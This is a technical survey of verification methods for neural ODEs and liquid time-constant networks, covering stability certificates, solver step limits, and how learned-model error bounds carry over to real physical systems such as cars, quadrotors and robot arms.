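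This is an advance over sampling, because a grid over the boundary of a 56-dimensional set would be impossible. But each vehicle reacts to at most a few others, which keeps the interval bounds tight. In both control tests, the equations of motion are known and only the controller is a network. Neither paper certifies a densely connected, fully learned vector field with dozens of state coordinates, and neither describes outward rounding.

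### Encouraging stability without proving it

Many training methods use the same mathematics but don't check the inequality afterwards. TisODE regularises the flow of a time-invariant neural ODE. SODEF aims for Lyapunov-stable equilibrium points, and LyaNet penalises states where a Lyapunov function does not decrease fast enough. *Robust Convolution Neural ODEs via Contractivity-promoting regularization* uses contraction penalties. A low penalty on the training samples does not prove that the inequality holds between those samples.

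Proving that an equilibrium is stable can be of little use unless we also know which initial states converge to it. For dx/dt = −x + 100x³, zero is stable, but only initial states with |x| below 0.1 converge to it.

Training can encourage a stability condition without proving that it holds. In the CIFAR-10 table, LyaNet with boundary sampling had the best accuracy under attack, 74.81%, but a certified accuracy of 0%. Its Lipschitz constant was unrestricted, so the margins at the sampled points could not guarantee the condition between them.

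Limiting the Lipschitz constant raised LyaNet's certified accuracy to 41.43%, close to FI-ODE's 42.27%. Without Lyapunov training, certified accuracy was 16.81%. Most of the gain therefore comes from combining a Lyapunov loss with a restricted network, and FI-ODE's more elaborate sampling adds little certified accuracy on this data set.

### Contraction by design, and what it costs

An architecture can also guarantee contraction for every choice of weights. For a field of the form −x + W tanh(x), it is enough that the absolute values in each row of W sum to at most 0.5. The maximum-norm formula then gives μ ≤ −0.5, and training can adjust the weights freely within this row-sum limit. *Robust Convolution Neural ODEs via Contractivity-promoting regularization* cites an earlier design, based on Hamiltonian systems, that also contracts by construction. A brief search up to October 2026 found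 no certified accuracy figures for a contracting neural ODE from 2025 or 2026, though it may have missed some.

Contraction of the ODE layer alone does not make a classifier robust. With μ = −0.5 and an end time of 1, the layer shrinks differences to 61% of their size, but an output layer that multiplies them by 10 then makes them about six times their original size. Such a large multiplier can lower the training loss, because contraction also brings images of different classes closer together.

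*Approximation properties of neural ODEs* (De Marinis, Murari and colleagues, 2025) makes this trade-off precise for an ODE layer between two linear layers of any width. The model can approximate every continuous function on a bounded region if either the flow's Lipschitz constant is limited or the norms of the linear layers' weights are fixed, but not if both constraints apply.

A model whose overall Lipschitz constant is at most 1 cannot closely fit the function 2x on [−1, 1]. Its outputs at −1 and 1 differ by at most 2, while those of 2x differ by 4, so the model is off by at least 1 at one of the two points. A robustness certificate requires the whole model to be insensitive to input changes, which limits the functions the model can represent.

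Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was also lower with the Lipschitz restriction. LyaNet with boundary sampling reached 82.83%, while FI-ODE, which adds the restriction, reached 78.34%. How much accuracy a classifier loses depends on the task, since a function that varies slowly between the classes needs little stretching.

### Does the solver preserve stability?

These certificates concern the exact flow, but a coarse Euler solver can turn a stable equation into an unstable one, as the earlier example dx/dt = −5x showed. The logarithmic norm helps find a safe step size. One Euler step of size h multiplies the distance between two states by at most ‖I + hJ‖, where J is an average of the Jacobian. In the maximum norm, this factor equals 1 + hμ(J) as long as no diagonal entry of I + hJ is negative.

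In the worked example, the diagonal entries of J are never below −1.5, so the solver contracts for every step size up to 2/3. With h = 0.1, each step multiplies distances by at most 0.95, so the initial radius of 0.1 is at most 0.036 after 20 steps, consistent with the bound for the exact flow. With h = 2, each step instead moves states near the origin farther from it, multiplying their distance by 1.2 to 1.4 along the solver's two main directions.

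In the Euclidean norm, Euler's method contracts if

h < 2|μ|/L²,

which can be much stricter. Adding −0.1z to the rotating field gives μ = −0.1 and L² = 1.01, so the step has to be below 0.198. Slow contraction combined with fast rotation therefore demands small steps. The backward Euler method, which evaluates the field at the end of the step, contracts for any step size when μ is negative, but it has to solve an equation at every step.

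Forward invariance can fail in a numerical solution, even with tiny steps, if the certificate has no margin. A field that rotates around the origin at unit angular speed keeps every disc centered there invariant, because the velocity is tangent to the disc's edge. An Euler step of size h from the edge follows that tangent and ends outside the disc, √(1 + h²) times as far from the origin.

Euler's method preserves some of the invariance if its steps are small enough. FI-ODE's projection keeps the scores non-negative by letting each score η fall at a rate of at most 100(e^(0.02η) − 1), which is at most 2.03η for scores between 0 and 1. An Euler step below 0.49 therefore cannot make a score negative, and the scores still sum to 1 because their velocities sum to zero. This does not show that the correct class keeps the highest score. Proving that would require checking where each step ends, not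 only the direction of the velocity at the boundary.

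## Are liquid time-constant and closed-form networks easier to verify?

A liquid time-constant network, or LTC, is a neural ODE whose equation keeps its state inside a fixed box, so it has a forward invariant set without any special training. *Liquid Time-constant Networks* (Hasani, Lechner and colleagues, 2020) describes the model. *Closed-form continuous-time neural networks* (Hasani, Lechner and colleagues, 2022) replaces the differential equation with an explicit formula that needs no solver, but leaves open whether the equation or the formula is easier to verify.

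### The equation and its free box

For one neuron with state x and input I, the LTC equation is

dx/dt = −(1/τ + f(x, I)) x + f(x, I) A.

Rearranging the terms makes it easier to read:

dx/dt = −x/τ + f(x, I)(A − x).

The leak term −x/τ pulls the state x towards 0. The other term pulls it towards a constant A, and the network f sets the strength of that pull. In the biological model behind the equation, x is a neuron's voltage and f describes a synapse. If a neuron has several synapses, each one adds a pull towards its own A.

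An ordinary continuous-time recurrent network uses −x/τ + f, so f does not affect how fast the leak acts. In an LTC, the total decay rate is 1/τ + f, and the effective time constant is

τ_sys = τ/(1 + τf).

If f lies between 0 and W, then τ_sys lies between τ/(1 + τW) and τ. For τ = 1 and W = 4, the neuron can respond up to five times as fast as it would with its leak alone.

The state bound is

min(0, A_min) ≤ x(t) ≤ max(0, A_max),

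where A_min and A_max are the smallest and largest A among the neuron's synapses. To derive it, let M be the upper limit. At x = M, the leak −M/τ is not positive because M is at least 0. No synapse pulls upwards either, because A is at most M and f is not negative. The velocity therefore cannot point out of the interval, and the same argument works at the lower end. Nagumo's theorem then makes the interval invariant. (The proof in the paper uses an Euler approximation at this point, which isn't rigorous on its own.)

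The box holds for all time and for every input signal, however large, and finding it doesn't require computing a trajectory. *Liquid Time-constant Recurrent Neural Networks as Universal Approximators* (2018) had already reported that the dynamics stay in a finite range.

The theorem needs the state to start inside the box and f never to be negative, but its statement omits both conditions. The proof assumes a sigmoid with values between 0 and 1, but Hasani and colleagues also allow tanh. With τ = 2, A = 1 and f close to −1, the equation is roughly dx/dt = 0.5x − 1, and a state that starts at 0 falls without limit.

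### How loose is the box?

Take a neuron with τ = 1, A = 1 and f = 1/(1 + e^(−I)), the sigmoid of the input I. If I stays between −0.1 and 0.1, f stays between 0.475 and 0.525. For a constant f the state settles at f/(1 + f), so in the long run it lies between 0.322 and 0.344. The box [0, 1], which holds for any input, is 45 times as wide.

Some of this slack is easy to remove. Since f is below 1, a state that starts below 0.5 cannot rise above 0.5, where the leak would balance the strongest possible pull. But [0, 0.5] is still more than 20 times too wide.

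A bounded state can also be very sensitive to its starting point. Suppose a neuron with τ = 1 and A = 1 excites itself through f = 4σ(20(x − 0.4)). Its state decays almost to 0 if it starts at 0.28 but climbs to about 0.8 if it starts at 0.30. Both trajectories stay inside the box, but a controller that reads this neuron could give very different commands. *Deep Sequence Modeling with Quantum Dynamics* (2026) makes the related point that the architecture of liquid networks does not control the Jacobian of f.

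The box is more useful as the start of a tighter analysis, because interval methods need a region on which to bound the Jacobian and the box provides one without a preliminary tube. If every A is either −1 or 1, the box is [−1, 1] and A − x never changes sign inside it. When f rises with the state of the sending neuron, a synapse with A = 1 always pushes the receiving neuron up, and one with A = −1 always pushes it down. The signs needed for the corner equations are then known in advance, although the equations are still subject to wrapping.

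### Products and input signals

A verifier only has to relax the activations in an ordinary continuous-time recurrent network, but in an LTC it also has to relax the product of f and x. If f varies over a range of width w_f and x over a range of width w_x, a linear approximation of the product can be off by up to w_f w_x/4. This error can reach 0.25 when f and x both range over [0, 1], but it stays below 0.001 when f is between 0.475 and 0.525 and x is between 0.30 and 0.36, so the product is mainly a problem for wide sets. Taylor models and polynomial zonotopes can store the product as a polynomial term, but that term uses up some of the degree they allow.

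The bounds also depend on how a tool writes the equation. With those same narrow ranges, interval arithmetic on the original form puts the velocity between −0.074 and 0.082, which is wider than necessary because f appears twice. The rearranged form gives the exact range, −0.056 to 0.067, but it would not if f depended on x as well as on I.

An LTC usually reads an input signal while it runs, so both the starting state and the input can be uncertain. A proof has to cover a set of functions I(t), such as every signal that stays within 0.1 of a recorded one. Checking only the constant signals is generally not enough. For example, if the input excites a neuron directly but inhibits it through a second, slower neuron, the first neuron responds most strongly just after the input jumps from low to high. A constant input can produce such a peak only near the start of the run.

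If the program holds each sensor reading until the next one arrives, each reading is a single unknown number, which a flowpipe tool can treat as an extra state coordinate with zero derivative. If the signal can vary between readings, the velocity bounds have to hold for every allowed value at every moment. This is easy in the one-neuron example because the velocity rises with f whenever x is below A. The constant signals −0.1 and 0.1 therefore give the lowest and highest trajectories, even if the real signal jumps around between those values. Every trajectory that starts in [0.30, 0.36] is between 0.317 and 0.348 at time 1.

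Statistical tube methods have more trouble with input signals. GoTube samples starting points from a finite-dimensional ball, whereas a set of signals has infinitely many dimensions. Holding each reading constant until the next one makes the number of dimensions finite, but every reading adds at least one.

### A solver that respects the box

Hasani and colleagues call the LTC equation stiff, meaning that ordinary Runge-Kutta solvers need very many steps. Their own solver uses the new state wherever the state appears linearly and the old state inside f. Solving for the new state gives

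x_new = (x + h f A)/(1 + h/τ + h f).

This is a weighted average of x, A and 0, with weights 1, hf and h/τ, so the solver's output stays in the box for every step size h if f is not negative. Ordinary Euler steps guarantee this only if h(1/τ + f) is at most 1, which limits h to 0.2 when τ = 1 and W = 4.

The box thus covers both the exact flow and the deployed model. Any tighter enclosure of the exact flow still needs a bound on the solver's error before it covers the model.

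### From the equation to a formula

The closed-form continuous-time network, or CfC, grew out of an attempt to solve the LTC equation. Hasani and colleagues start from one neuron whose f depends only on the input. They change the equation so that the leak also pulls towards A instead of 0. They then replace the integral of f over time with t times its latest value, and add a factor f(−I):

x(t) ≈ A + (x(0) − A) e^(−(1/τ + f(I)) t) f(−I).

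The preprint *Closed-form Continuous-time Neural Networks* (Hasani, Lechner and colleagues, 2021) proves that the error is at most |x(0) − A| e^(−t/τ), and that no smaller bound holds for every signal. But this is the formula's error relative to the changed equation. The values below are for τ = 1, A = 1, x(0) = 0.3 and a constant f = 0.5.

| Time | Original equation | Changed equation | Formula |
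|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.650 |
| 2 | 0.332 | 0.965 | 0.983 |
| 10 | 0.333 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The formula does not match even the original LTC's starting state, and it settles at A instead of the LTC's equilibrium. A verifier therefore cannot use the published error bound to extend a proof about the formula to the LTC.

Hasani and colleagues say that the change has only a marginal effect in numerical experiments. They tested the formula on a trained driving network with 19 neurons and 253 synapses, using recordings from real drives. The mean squared error was 0.006, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.08. Because this figure is an average over recordings, it does not provide the worst-case bound needed for a proof.

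For a single neuron of this kind with a constant input, the approximation is unnecessary because the original equation is linear and has an elementary exact solution. The survey *Continuous-Time Machine Learning* (2026) also describes later work that uses a recursive algorithm to compute an exact closed form of the LTC to any chosen precision.

The CfC that people train departs further from the LTC. Its update is

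x_new = s g(x, I) + (1 − s) h(x, I), with s = σ(−f(x, I) t),

where f, g and h are networks that share their first layers, and t comes from the observation's time stamp. The gate s mixes the outputs of g and h separately in each coordinate. A sigmoid replaces the exponential because the exponential made gradients vanish in training.

A CfC's weights are trained directly in this formula, so the CfC need not approximate any particular LTC. The errors in the table therefore don't affect a proof about the deployed CfC. The LTC's state bound doesn't apply to the CfC, but each new coordinate of the CfC's state lies between the outputs of g and h. If both networks end in tanh, the state stays in [−1, 1] after the first update.

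### What a verifier gains and loses

A CfC update is a fixed, finite computation. It has no truncation error and no step sizes that depend on the input, so a verifier for ordinary networks can analyse it if the verifier supports products. Multiplying f by t is a linear operation if t is known exactly, but uncertain time stamps add another product.

A small example shows the effect of the gate. Let the input I lie in [0.4, 0.6], with t = 1, f = −2I, g = tanh(I) and h = tanh(I + 0.5). The previous state plays no part here. The ranges are:

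- gate s: 0.690 to 0.769;
- g: 0.380 to 0.537;
- h: 0.716 to 0.800.

| Method | New state |
|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic, with s and 1 − s treated as independent | 0.428 to 0.661 |
| Weighted average, with the same s in both terms | 0.458 to 0.619 |
| True range | 0.484 to 0.598 |

Plain interval arithmetic doubles the width of the range. Using the same s in both terms removes most of the excess. The rest comes from ignoring that s, g and h all depend on the same input. Linear bounds through the shared layers could remove some of it.

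The new state is then an input to the next update, so the verifier has to unroll the updates, as with any recurrent network. The overestimation can build up from one update to the next.

Gruenbacher and colleagues propose closed-form models as a way to make GoTube faster. The speed gain is plausible, since a CfC trained almost ten times as fast per epoch as an LTC in a test on simulated walking, with a slightly smaller error. But GoTube samples only the surface of the initial ball, and for a CfC the worst starting point may lie inside it. Hasani and colleagues point out that a CfC, unlike the exact flow, is not necessarily one-to-one, so the boundary of the initial set need not become the boundary of the reachable set.

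### The verification evidence

The reach-tube evidence for LTCs comes from the cart-pole tests by Gruenbacher and colleagues, in which only GoTube reached 10 seconds. LRT-NG succeeded over a shorter time horizon for the LTC controller than for the continuous-time recurrent one, but the benchmark settings fixed both horizons, so the difference does not show that the LTC is harder to verify.

The volumes at 10 seconds imply that GoTube's tube for the recurrent controller was about 1.2 times as wide as its tube for the LTC. The comparison covers only one trained controller of each kind, so such a small difference is weak evidence about the architectures.

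The free box could not have replaced these tubes because it bounds the controller's neurons but not the cart's position or the pole's angle, and safety depends on those. The tests also had no uncertain external signal, because the controller's input was the state of the cart-pole.

A short, incomplete search up to October 2026 found one newer proof about a liquid model. *Liquid-Graph Time-Constant Network for Multi-Agent Systems Control* (2024) adapts the LTC to groups of agents that exchange information over a graph. It proves that hidden states starting in [−1, 1] stay there if the decay parameters are positive and the matrices coupling the agents satisfy a non-negativity condition. Like the original LTC bound, this result limits the network's internal state but does not prove that the agents avoid collisions.

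Hasani and colleagues provide only empirical evidence for CfCs. In a lane-keeping task, they found that the CfC's attention stayed on the same parts of the camera image under heavy noise, while the attention of convolutional networks and LSTMs (a common type of recurrent network) shifted. This result does not bound the steering command over a set of images.

The recurrent part of that lane-keeping CfC has only about 4,000 trainable parameters, so unrolling a few dozen updates for an ordinary network verifier looks feasible, at least if the proof starts from the features that the vision layers extract instead of from the pixels. This doesn't look feasible for LFM2, a family of liquid-inspired models with between 350 million and 8.3 billion parameters, according to *Continuous-Time Machine Learning*.

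## What does a proof about a learned dynamics model say about the real system?

A neural ODE that models a physical system has a model error, the difference between the learned vector field g and the real system's vector field f. A safety argument for the real system has to account for this error. Usually, the argument is that the real system is safe because the learned model is safe and close to the real system.

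For the conclusion to follow, the learned model has to be safe with some room to spare, and "close" has to mean that

‖f(x) − g(x)‖ ≤ ε

at every state x that the real system may visit. A low average error on test data is not enough. An error of 1 on 0.2% of the states and no error elsewhere gives a mean squared error of only 0.002. If the system settles at a point inside that 0.2%, it spends most of its time where the model is wrong.

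Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues (2025) show in *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* that a network with a low average error can still make larger errors on some inputs. They took a network that predicts the next 50 states of a system with quadratic equations. Its mean squared error on validation data was 0.002, a typical error of about 0.045. They then searched the whole input region for predictions off by more than 0.1 in any coordinate. They proved that the network meets this tolerance on 99.03% of the region, but also found 29 counterexamples.

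### How model error grows

If the real and learned trajectories start from the same state and g has Lipschitz constant L, Grönwall's bound keeps them within

ε (e^(Lt) − 1)/L

of each other. With L = 1 and ε = 0.01, this radius is 0.017 at t = 1 and 1.47 at t = 5. With L = 3, it is about 10,900 at t = 5. If the learned field instead contracts at rate 1, the radius is ε(1 − e^(−t)), which stays below 0.01 for all time.

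A safety proof can enlarge the learned model's enclosure by this radius before comparing it with the unsafe set. Another option is to put the error into the model itself and compute a flowpipe for

dz/dt = g(z) + d, ‖d‖ ≤ ε,

where the disturbance d may change at every moment. This is often tighter, because the flowpipe tool can use the direction of the dynamics and not only L. For the rotating field, which has L = 1 but preserves distances, the disturbance moves a trajectory by at most εt. That is 0.05 at t = 5 instead of 1.47.

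### Where the error bound has to hold

This argument has a circularity, because the error bound has to hold wherever the real system goes, but we use the bound to work out where that is.

If we use the real system's Lipschitz constant in place of the learned model's, the error only has to be small along the learned trajectories, which we can compute. But we don't know that constant, because the real system is unknown.

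One can avoid this problem by fixing a region in advance, establishing the error bound ε on all of it, and checking that the enlarged tube stays strictly inside. As in the remainder check for Taylor models, the bound holds until a real trajectory first reaches the boundary of the region. Until then, it keeps the trajectory in the enlarged tube, which does not touch the boundary, so the trajectory cannot reach it.

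For example, suppose the learned field is g(x) = x, x starts in [−0.1, 0.1], and the error bound ε = 0.01 is known to hold for |x| ≤ 1. At t = 2, the learned trajectories fill about ±0.74 and the enlarged tube about ±0.80, so the argument is valid because the tube is still within |x| ≤ 1. The enlarged tube reaches ±1 at about t = 2.2, while the learned trajectories stay inside until about t = 2.3. Between those times, a real trajectory may already have entered a region where the error has no known bound, even though every learned trajectory is still within |x| ≤ 1.

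Abate and colleagues define a trajectory as a path that never leaves the region of interest, so their safety theorem does not cover a real system that leaves the region and comes back through the unsafe set. To rule out such an exit, one must also check that the flowpipe of the disturbed model stays strictly inside the region.

### The cruise-control study

The adaptive cruise control test by Manzanas Lopez and colleagues used the same neural controller with the original equations of the cars and with two learned models, one linear and one nonlinear.

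| Model of the cars | Seconds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original equations | 14.9 | safe |
| Linear neural ODE | 0.86 | safe |
| Nonlinear neural ODE | 998.7 | safe |

The computed sets were similar, though the original equations gave the smallest and the linear neural ODE gave the largest. The linear neural ODE was 17 times as fast to analyse as the original equations, and the nonlinear neural ODE took 67 times as long.

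The agreement is encouraging, but it does not bound the model error, because two different fields can have the same reachable sets. For example, rotating a disc of radius 1 about its centre at unit angular speed gives the same disc at all times, whether the rotation is clockwise or anticlockwise. Yet at any point on the edge, the two velocities are opposite and differ by 2.

The learned models also share a possible source of error. Both take the relations between position, speed and acceleration as given, and learn only how fast the two accelerations change. The learned part takes as input the two accelerations and what appear to be the two acceleration commands, but not speed. If air resistance makes a car's acceleration change differently at high speed, neither network can represent this, whatever its weights.

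Suppose the learned part were off by a constant 0.01 m/s³ for one car. After 5 seconds the car's position would be off by 0.01 × 5³/6, or about 0.21 metres, if nothing reacted to the difference. The controller does react, which could make the error smaller or larger. Extending the proof to the original equations would require a bound on the learned part's error over the whole operating region. The study reports no such bound, but it doesn't need one here because it also analyses the original equations directly. Neither analysis covers the difference between those equations and an actual car.

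### Proving the bound from known equations

If f is known, a computer can prove the error bound. Abate and colleagues do this in a loop to build neural abstractions. A learner trains a ReLU network on sampled states. A certifier then uses dReal, a constraint solver for nonlinear arithmetic, to search the region for a state at which the error exceeds the bound. If it finds one, the learner adds that state and others near it to the training data and retrains the network. If dReal proves that there is none, the bound holds everywhere in the region.

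The network divides the region into polyhedra and defines an affine vector field on each. SpaceEx, a tool for such piecewise systems, computes the flowpipe, treating the error as a disturbance. The table compares this with running Flow* on the original equations, with times in seconds.

| System | Flow* | Neural abstraction |
|---|---|---|
| Jet engine | 1.3 | 215 |
| Steam governor | 62 | 219 |
| Exponential | blew up after 1,034 | 308 |
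| Water tank | no result | 49 |
| Non-Lipschitz 1 | no result | 19 |
| Non-Lipschitz 2 | no result | 59 |

For the first two systems, using a network only makes the analysis slower. It helps with the last three, whose equations contain roots with infinite slope at zero. Such a system can have several solutions from one starting point. Under dx/dt = √x, for instance, a state at 0 may stay there or leave at any moment. The abstraction covers all of these solutions, because the theorem only compares velocities and does not need f to be Lipschitz. Neural abstractions with smooth activations also work. *On the Trade-off Between Efficiency and Precision of Neural Abstraction* (2023) uses sigmoid networks, which Flow* can analyse even when it cannot analyse the original system.

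The certified errors are substantial. In Abate and colleagues' repeated runs on the jet engine, the average bound fell from 0.11 for a network with 10 hidden units to 0.058 for one with two layers of 15. The jet engine's field has a Lipschitz constant of at least 3, so with ε = 0.058 Grönwall's bound would add a radius of about 1.7 by the end of the 1.5-second run, in a region only 2 wide. Treating the error as a disturbance in each affine piece makes a proof possible.

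dReal is also slow on larger networks. Mathiesen and colleagues avoid nonlinear constraint solving by cutting the region into boxes. In each box they replace f by its tangent at the centre plus an interval for the remainder, and a network verifier checks that g stays within ε of every function in that band. If the remainder is too wide, or if a counterexample turns out to be false when they evaluate the real f, they split the box.

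This method was tested on ten systems, the largest a spacecraft with seven coordinates, each with a network of three 64-unit layers. It certified every bound in at most 95 seconds, while dReal finished two of the ten within an hour. For the water tank, this method took 0.56 seconds and dReal took 459. When the bound fails somewhere, the method returns the boxes where it holds, so a later safety proof can still succeed if the enlarged tube avoids the remaining boxes.

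The same method can compare two networks. Mathiesen and colleagues trained a network with 4.2 million parameters on trajectories of the Lorenz system, a standard chaotic system, and then trained a network with 67,000 parameters to copy it. The method checked 3.5 million boxes in 89 hours for a tolerance of 0.6. The result bounds the difference between the two networks, but not the distance of either from the Lorenz system, because the large network has its own error as a model of that system.

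### Estimating the bound from data

If a system's equations are unknown, measurements give the learned model's error only at the measured states. Any statement about the error at states in between needs an assumption.

One assumption is that the error changes slowly. Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2020), in *Planning with Learned Dynamics*, use the bound

ε = L_e b + e,

where L_e is a Lipschitz constant for f − g, b is the largest distance from any state in the domain to the nearest training point, and e is the largest training error. In their one-dimensional illustration, L_e = 0.192, b = 0.363 and e = 0.116, so ε is 0.186, or 1.6 times the largest training error.

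The training data have to be dense for this to be useful. Covering a unit cube so that every point is within 0.1 of a grid point takes 64 grid points in two dimensions and about 4.8 million in six. Knuth and colleagues therefore trust the model only within a certain distance of the training data and plan paths that stay there. Their model predicts the next state instead of the velocity, so ε is the error of one step. If the predicted state is at least ε inside the trusted domain, the real system also lands inside it, which resolves the circularity one step at a time.

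L_e is also unknown. Knuth and colleagues estimate it by fitting an extreme-value distribution to groups of random sample pairs, much as GoTube does, so they can also miss a small region where the error changes sharply. The stated confidence holds only in the limit of infinitely many pairs per group. The planner needs three such constants, so 95% confidence in each gives about 86% overall. In their tests with learned models of a quadrotor and a seven-joint robot arm, the robot could leave its planned path and become unsafe when the planner ignored the error bound and the conditions for a tracking controller.

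A Gaussian process makes a different smoothness assumption. It is a statistical model that gives each prediction a standard deviation σ(x), which is small near the data and grows away from them. If we fit one to the differences between measured and learned velocities, and the measurements are exact, its prediction of the difference at x is off by at most Bσ(x) in each coordinate. B bounds the size of the true difference function in a norm that depends on the kernel, the formula we choose for how strongly values at nearby states are related.

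With the kernel e^(−(x−y)²/2), one measurement at x = 0, and B = 2, the bound is 0.2 at a distance of 0.1, 1.6 at a distance of 1, and 2 far away. The data cannot establish B or show that the kernel is right. With noisy measurements, the multiplier is larger and the bound holds only with a stated probability. Knuth and colleagues note that Gaussian processes can model random dynamics, which their own method cannot, but that the uncertainty grows without bound over long plans unless a known feedback controller limits it.

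Reachset conformance uses recorded runs instead of single velocities, and enlarges the disturbance until the model's reachable sets contain every recorded run. For example, the model dx/dt = −x predicts 0.368 at time 1 from a start at 1. If the real system reaches 0.374, a disturbance of up to 0.0097 is enough to explain the difference. But the real velocity error may have been 0.05 for part of the run and −0.05 for another part, and mostly cancelled. The smallest disturbance that explains the data is therefore a lower bound on the true ε. A safety proof that uses this smallest disturbance assumes that future runs will be no worse than the recorded ones.

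Conformal prediction gives a probability instead, using the same ranking argument as for randomly sampled trajectories. Here we rank the distances between runs of the real system and the model's predictions. After 99 calibration runs, the next random run under the same conditions has at least a 99% probability of staying within the largest of these distances from the model's prediction, so we can enlarge the model's tube by that distance without knowing L or ε.

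Calibrating on whole runs matters because velocity errors measured at 99 random states would give a guarantee for only one more random state. A trajectory passes through infinitely many states, and these are determined by its dynamics rather than drawn at random.

### What "certified" means in the Taylor-model work

Shen and Chou call the neural dynamics in their robot experiments certified, but they note that the guarantees hold for the learned dynamics. Their training minimizes prediction error plus a penalty based on the total width of the model's computed reachable sets over a run. This penalty makes the model easier to verify but does not guarantee that its error is small. Shen and Chou suggest adding a model-error bound, for instance from conformal prediction, but do not compute one.

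The training data came from a physics simulator for one task, pushing a T-shaped object with a robot, and from known equations of motion for the other, flying a quadrotor. For each of 1,000 random initial sets, Shen and Chou ran 64 starting states through the simulated system and compared the volume of the box around the results with the volume of the model's computed set. The computed volumes were much closer to the sampled ones with certified training than with ordinary training, and the predictions were only slightly worse.

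This comparison measures how tight the sets are but does not test whether they contain the real states, since two boxes can have similar volumes without overlapping. Shen and Chou also plot states from the computed sets next to simulated trajectories, and the two overlap closely. This is good evidence for the plotted cases, but it does not give a value for ε.

Their planner treats sensing errors, modelling errors and disturbances all as uncertainty about the current state. This does not cover a model error that recurs at every step. If the model predicts that a state stays put and the real state moves by 0.01 per step, an initial uncertainty of 0.05 covers only five steps. Replanning from a new measurement every few steps limits how much error accumulates, but the longer prediction is still unsound.

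In simulations with large disturbances, the planner succeeded more often than one that ignored reachable sets, especially with the quadrotor. In a hardware test that Shen and Chou describe as qualitative, a robot arm completed the pushing task while replanning about ten times a second.

Pushing is a hard case for any error bound because the object's motion changes abruptly on contact. Suppose the object is at rest until the pusher touches it and then moves at speed 1. A continuous network must also output the speeds in between, so it is wrong by at least 0.5 somewhere near the contact, however much data it is trained on. The error also has no finite Lipschitz constant there. Shen and Chou list contact among the problems their framework does not yet handle well.

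### Noise, hidden state and distribution shift

Measurement noise breaks the Lipschitz estimate. Knuth and colleagues point out that if two samples have the same state but different measured outcomes, the slope between them is infinite. Their method assumes that the real system is deterministic and, implicitly, that the measurements are exact. Noise is even worse for velocities, which are usually computed from positions. With positions accurate to ±0.001 and readings every 0.01 seconds, the velocity between two readings can be off by 0.2.

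Randomness in the system itself is a separate problem. Abate and colleagues allow a real disturbance of size up to δ if the network's error is at most ε − δ. Gaussian noise is unbounded, so a model that includes it needs a probabilistic guarantee or a justified cut-off.

If a model's input leaves out part of the system's state, it may not determine what happens next. Shen and Chou's planning model for the quadrotor uses only its position, 3 of the 12 state coordinates. Suppose two quadrotors are at the same point and receive the same command, but one is flying left at 1 m/s and the other right at 1 m/s. A model given only position and command predicts the same velocity for both, so it must be wrong by at least 1 m/s for one of them. In practice, a low-level controller steers the quadrotor towards the commanded velocity, so the error should be large mainly just after the command changes. More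 position data would not remove this error. The model needs velocity as an input, or ε must be large enough to cover every value the velocity can take.

Conformal prediction assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs, and distribution shift breaks this assumption. A planner alone can cause such a shift. When it searches for the best path according to the model, it tends to find states where the model's predictions are too favorable, and random calibration runs may rarely have visited those states. A bound that holds at every state in a region remains valid there regardless of how often the system visits each state.

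If the system changes, for example through worn tyres or a heavier load, the bound ε no longer applies unless it already allowed for the change. One can compare measured and predicted motion during operation and stop relying on the proof if the difference exceeds what ε and the sensor noise allow. This check can detect that the bound has failed, but only at states the system has already reached.
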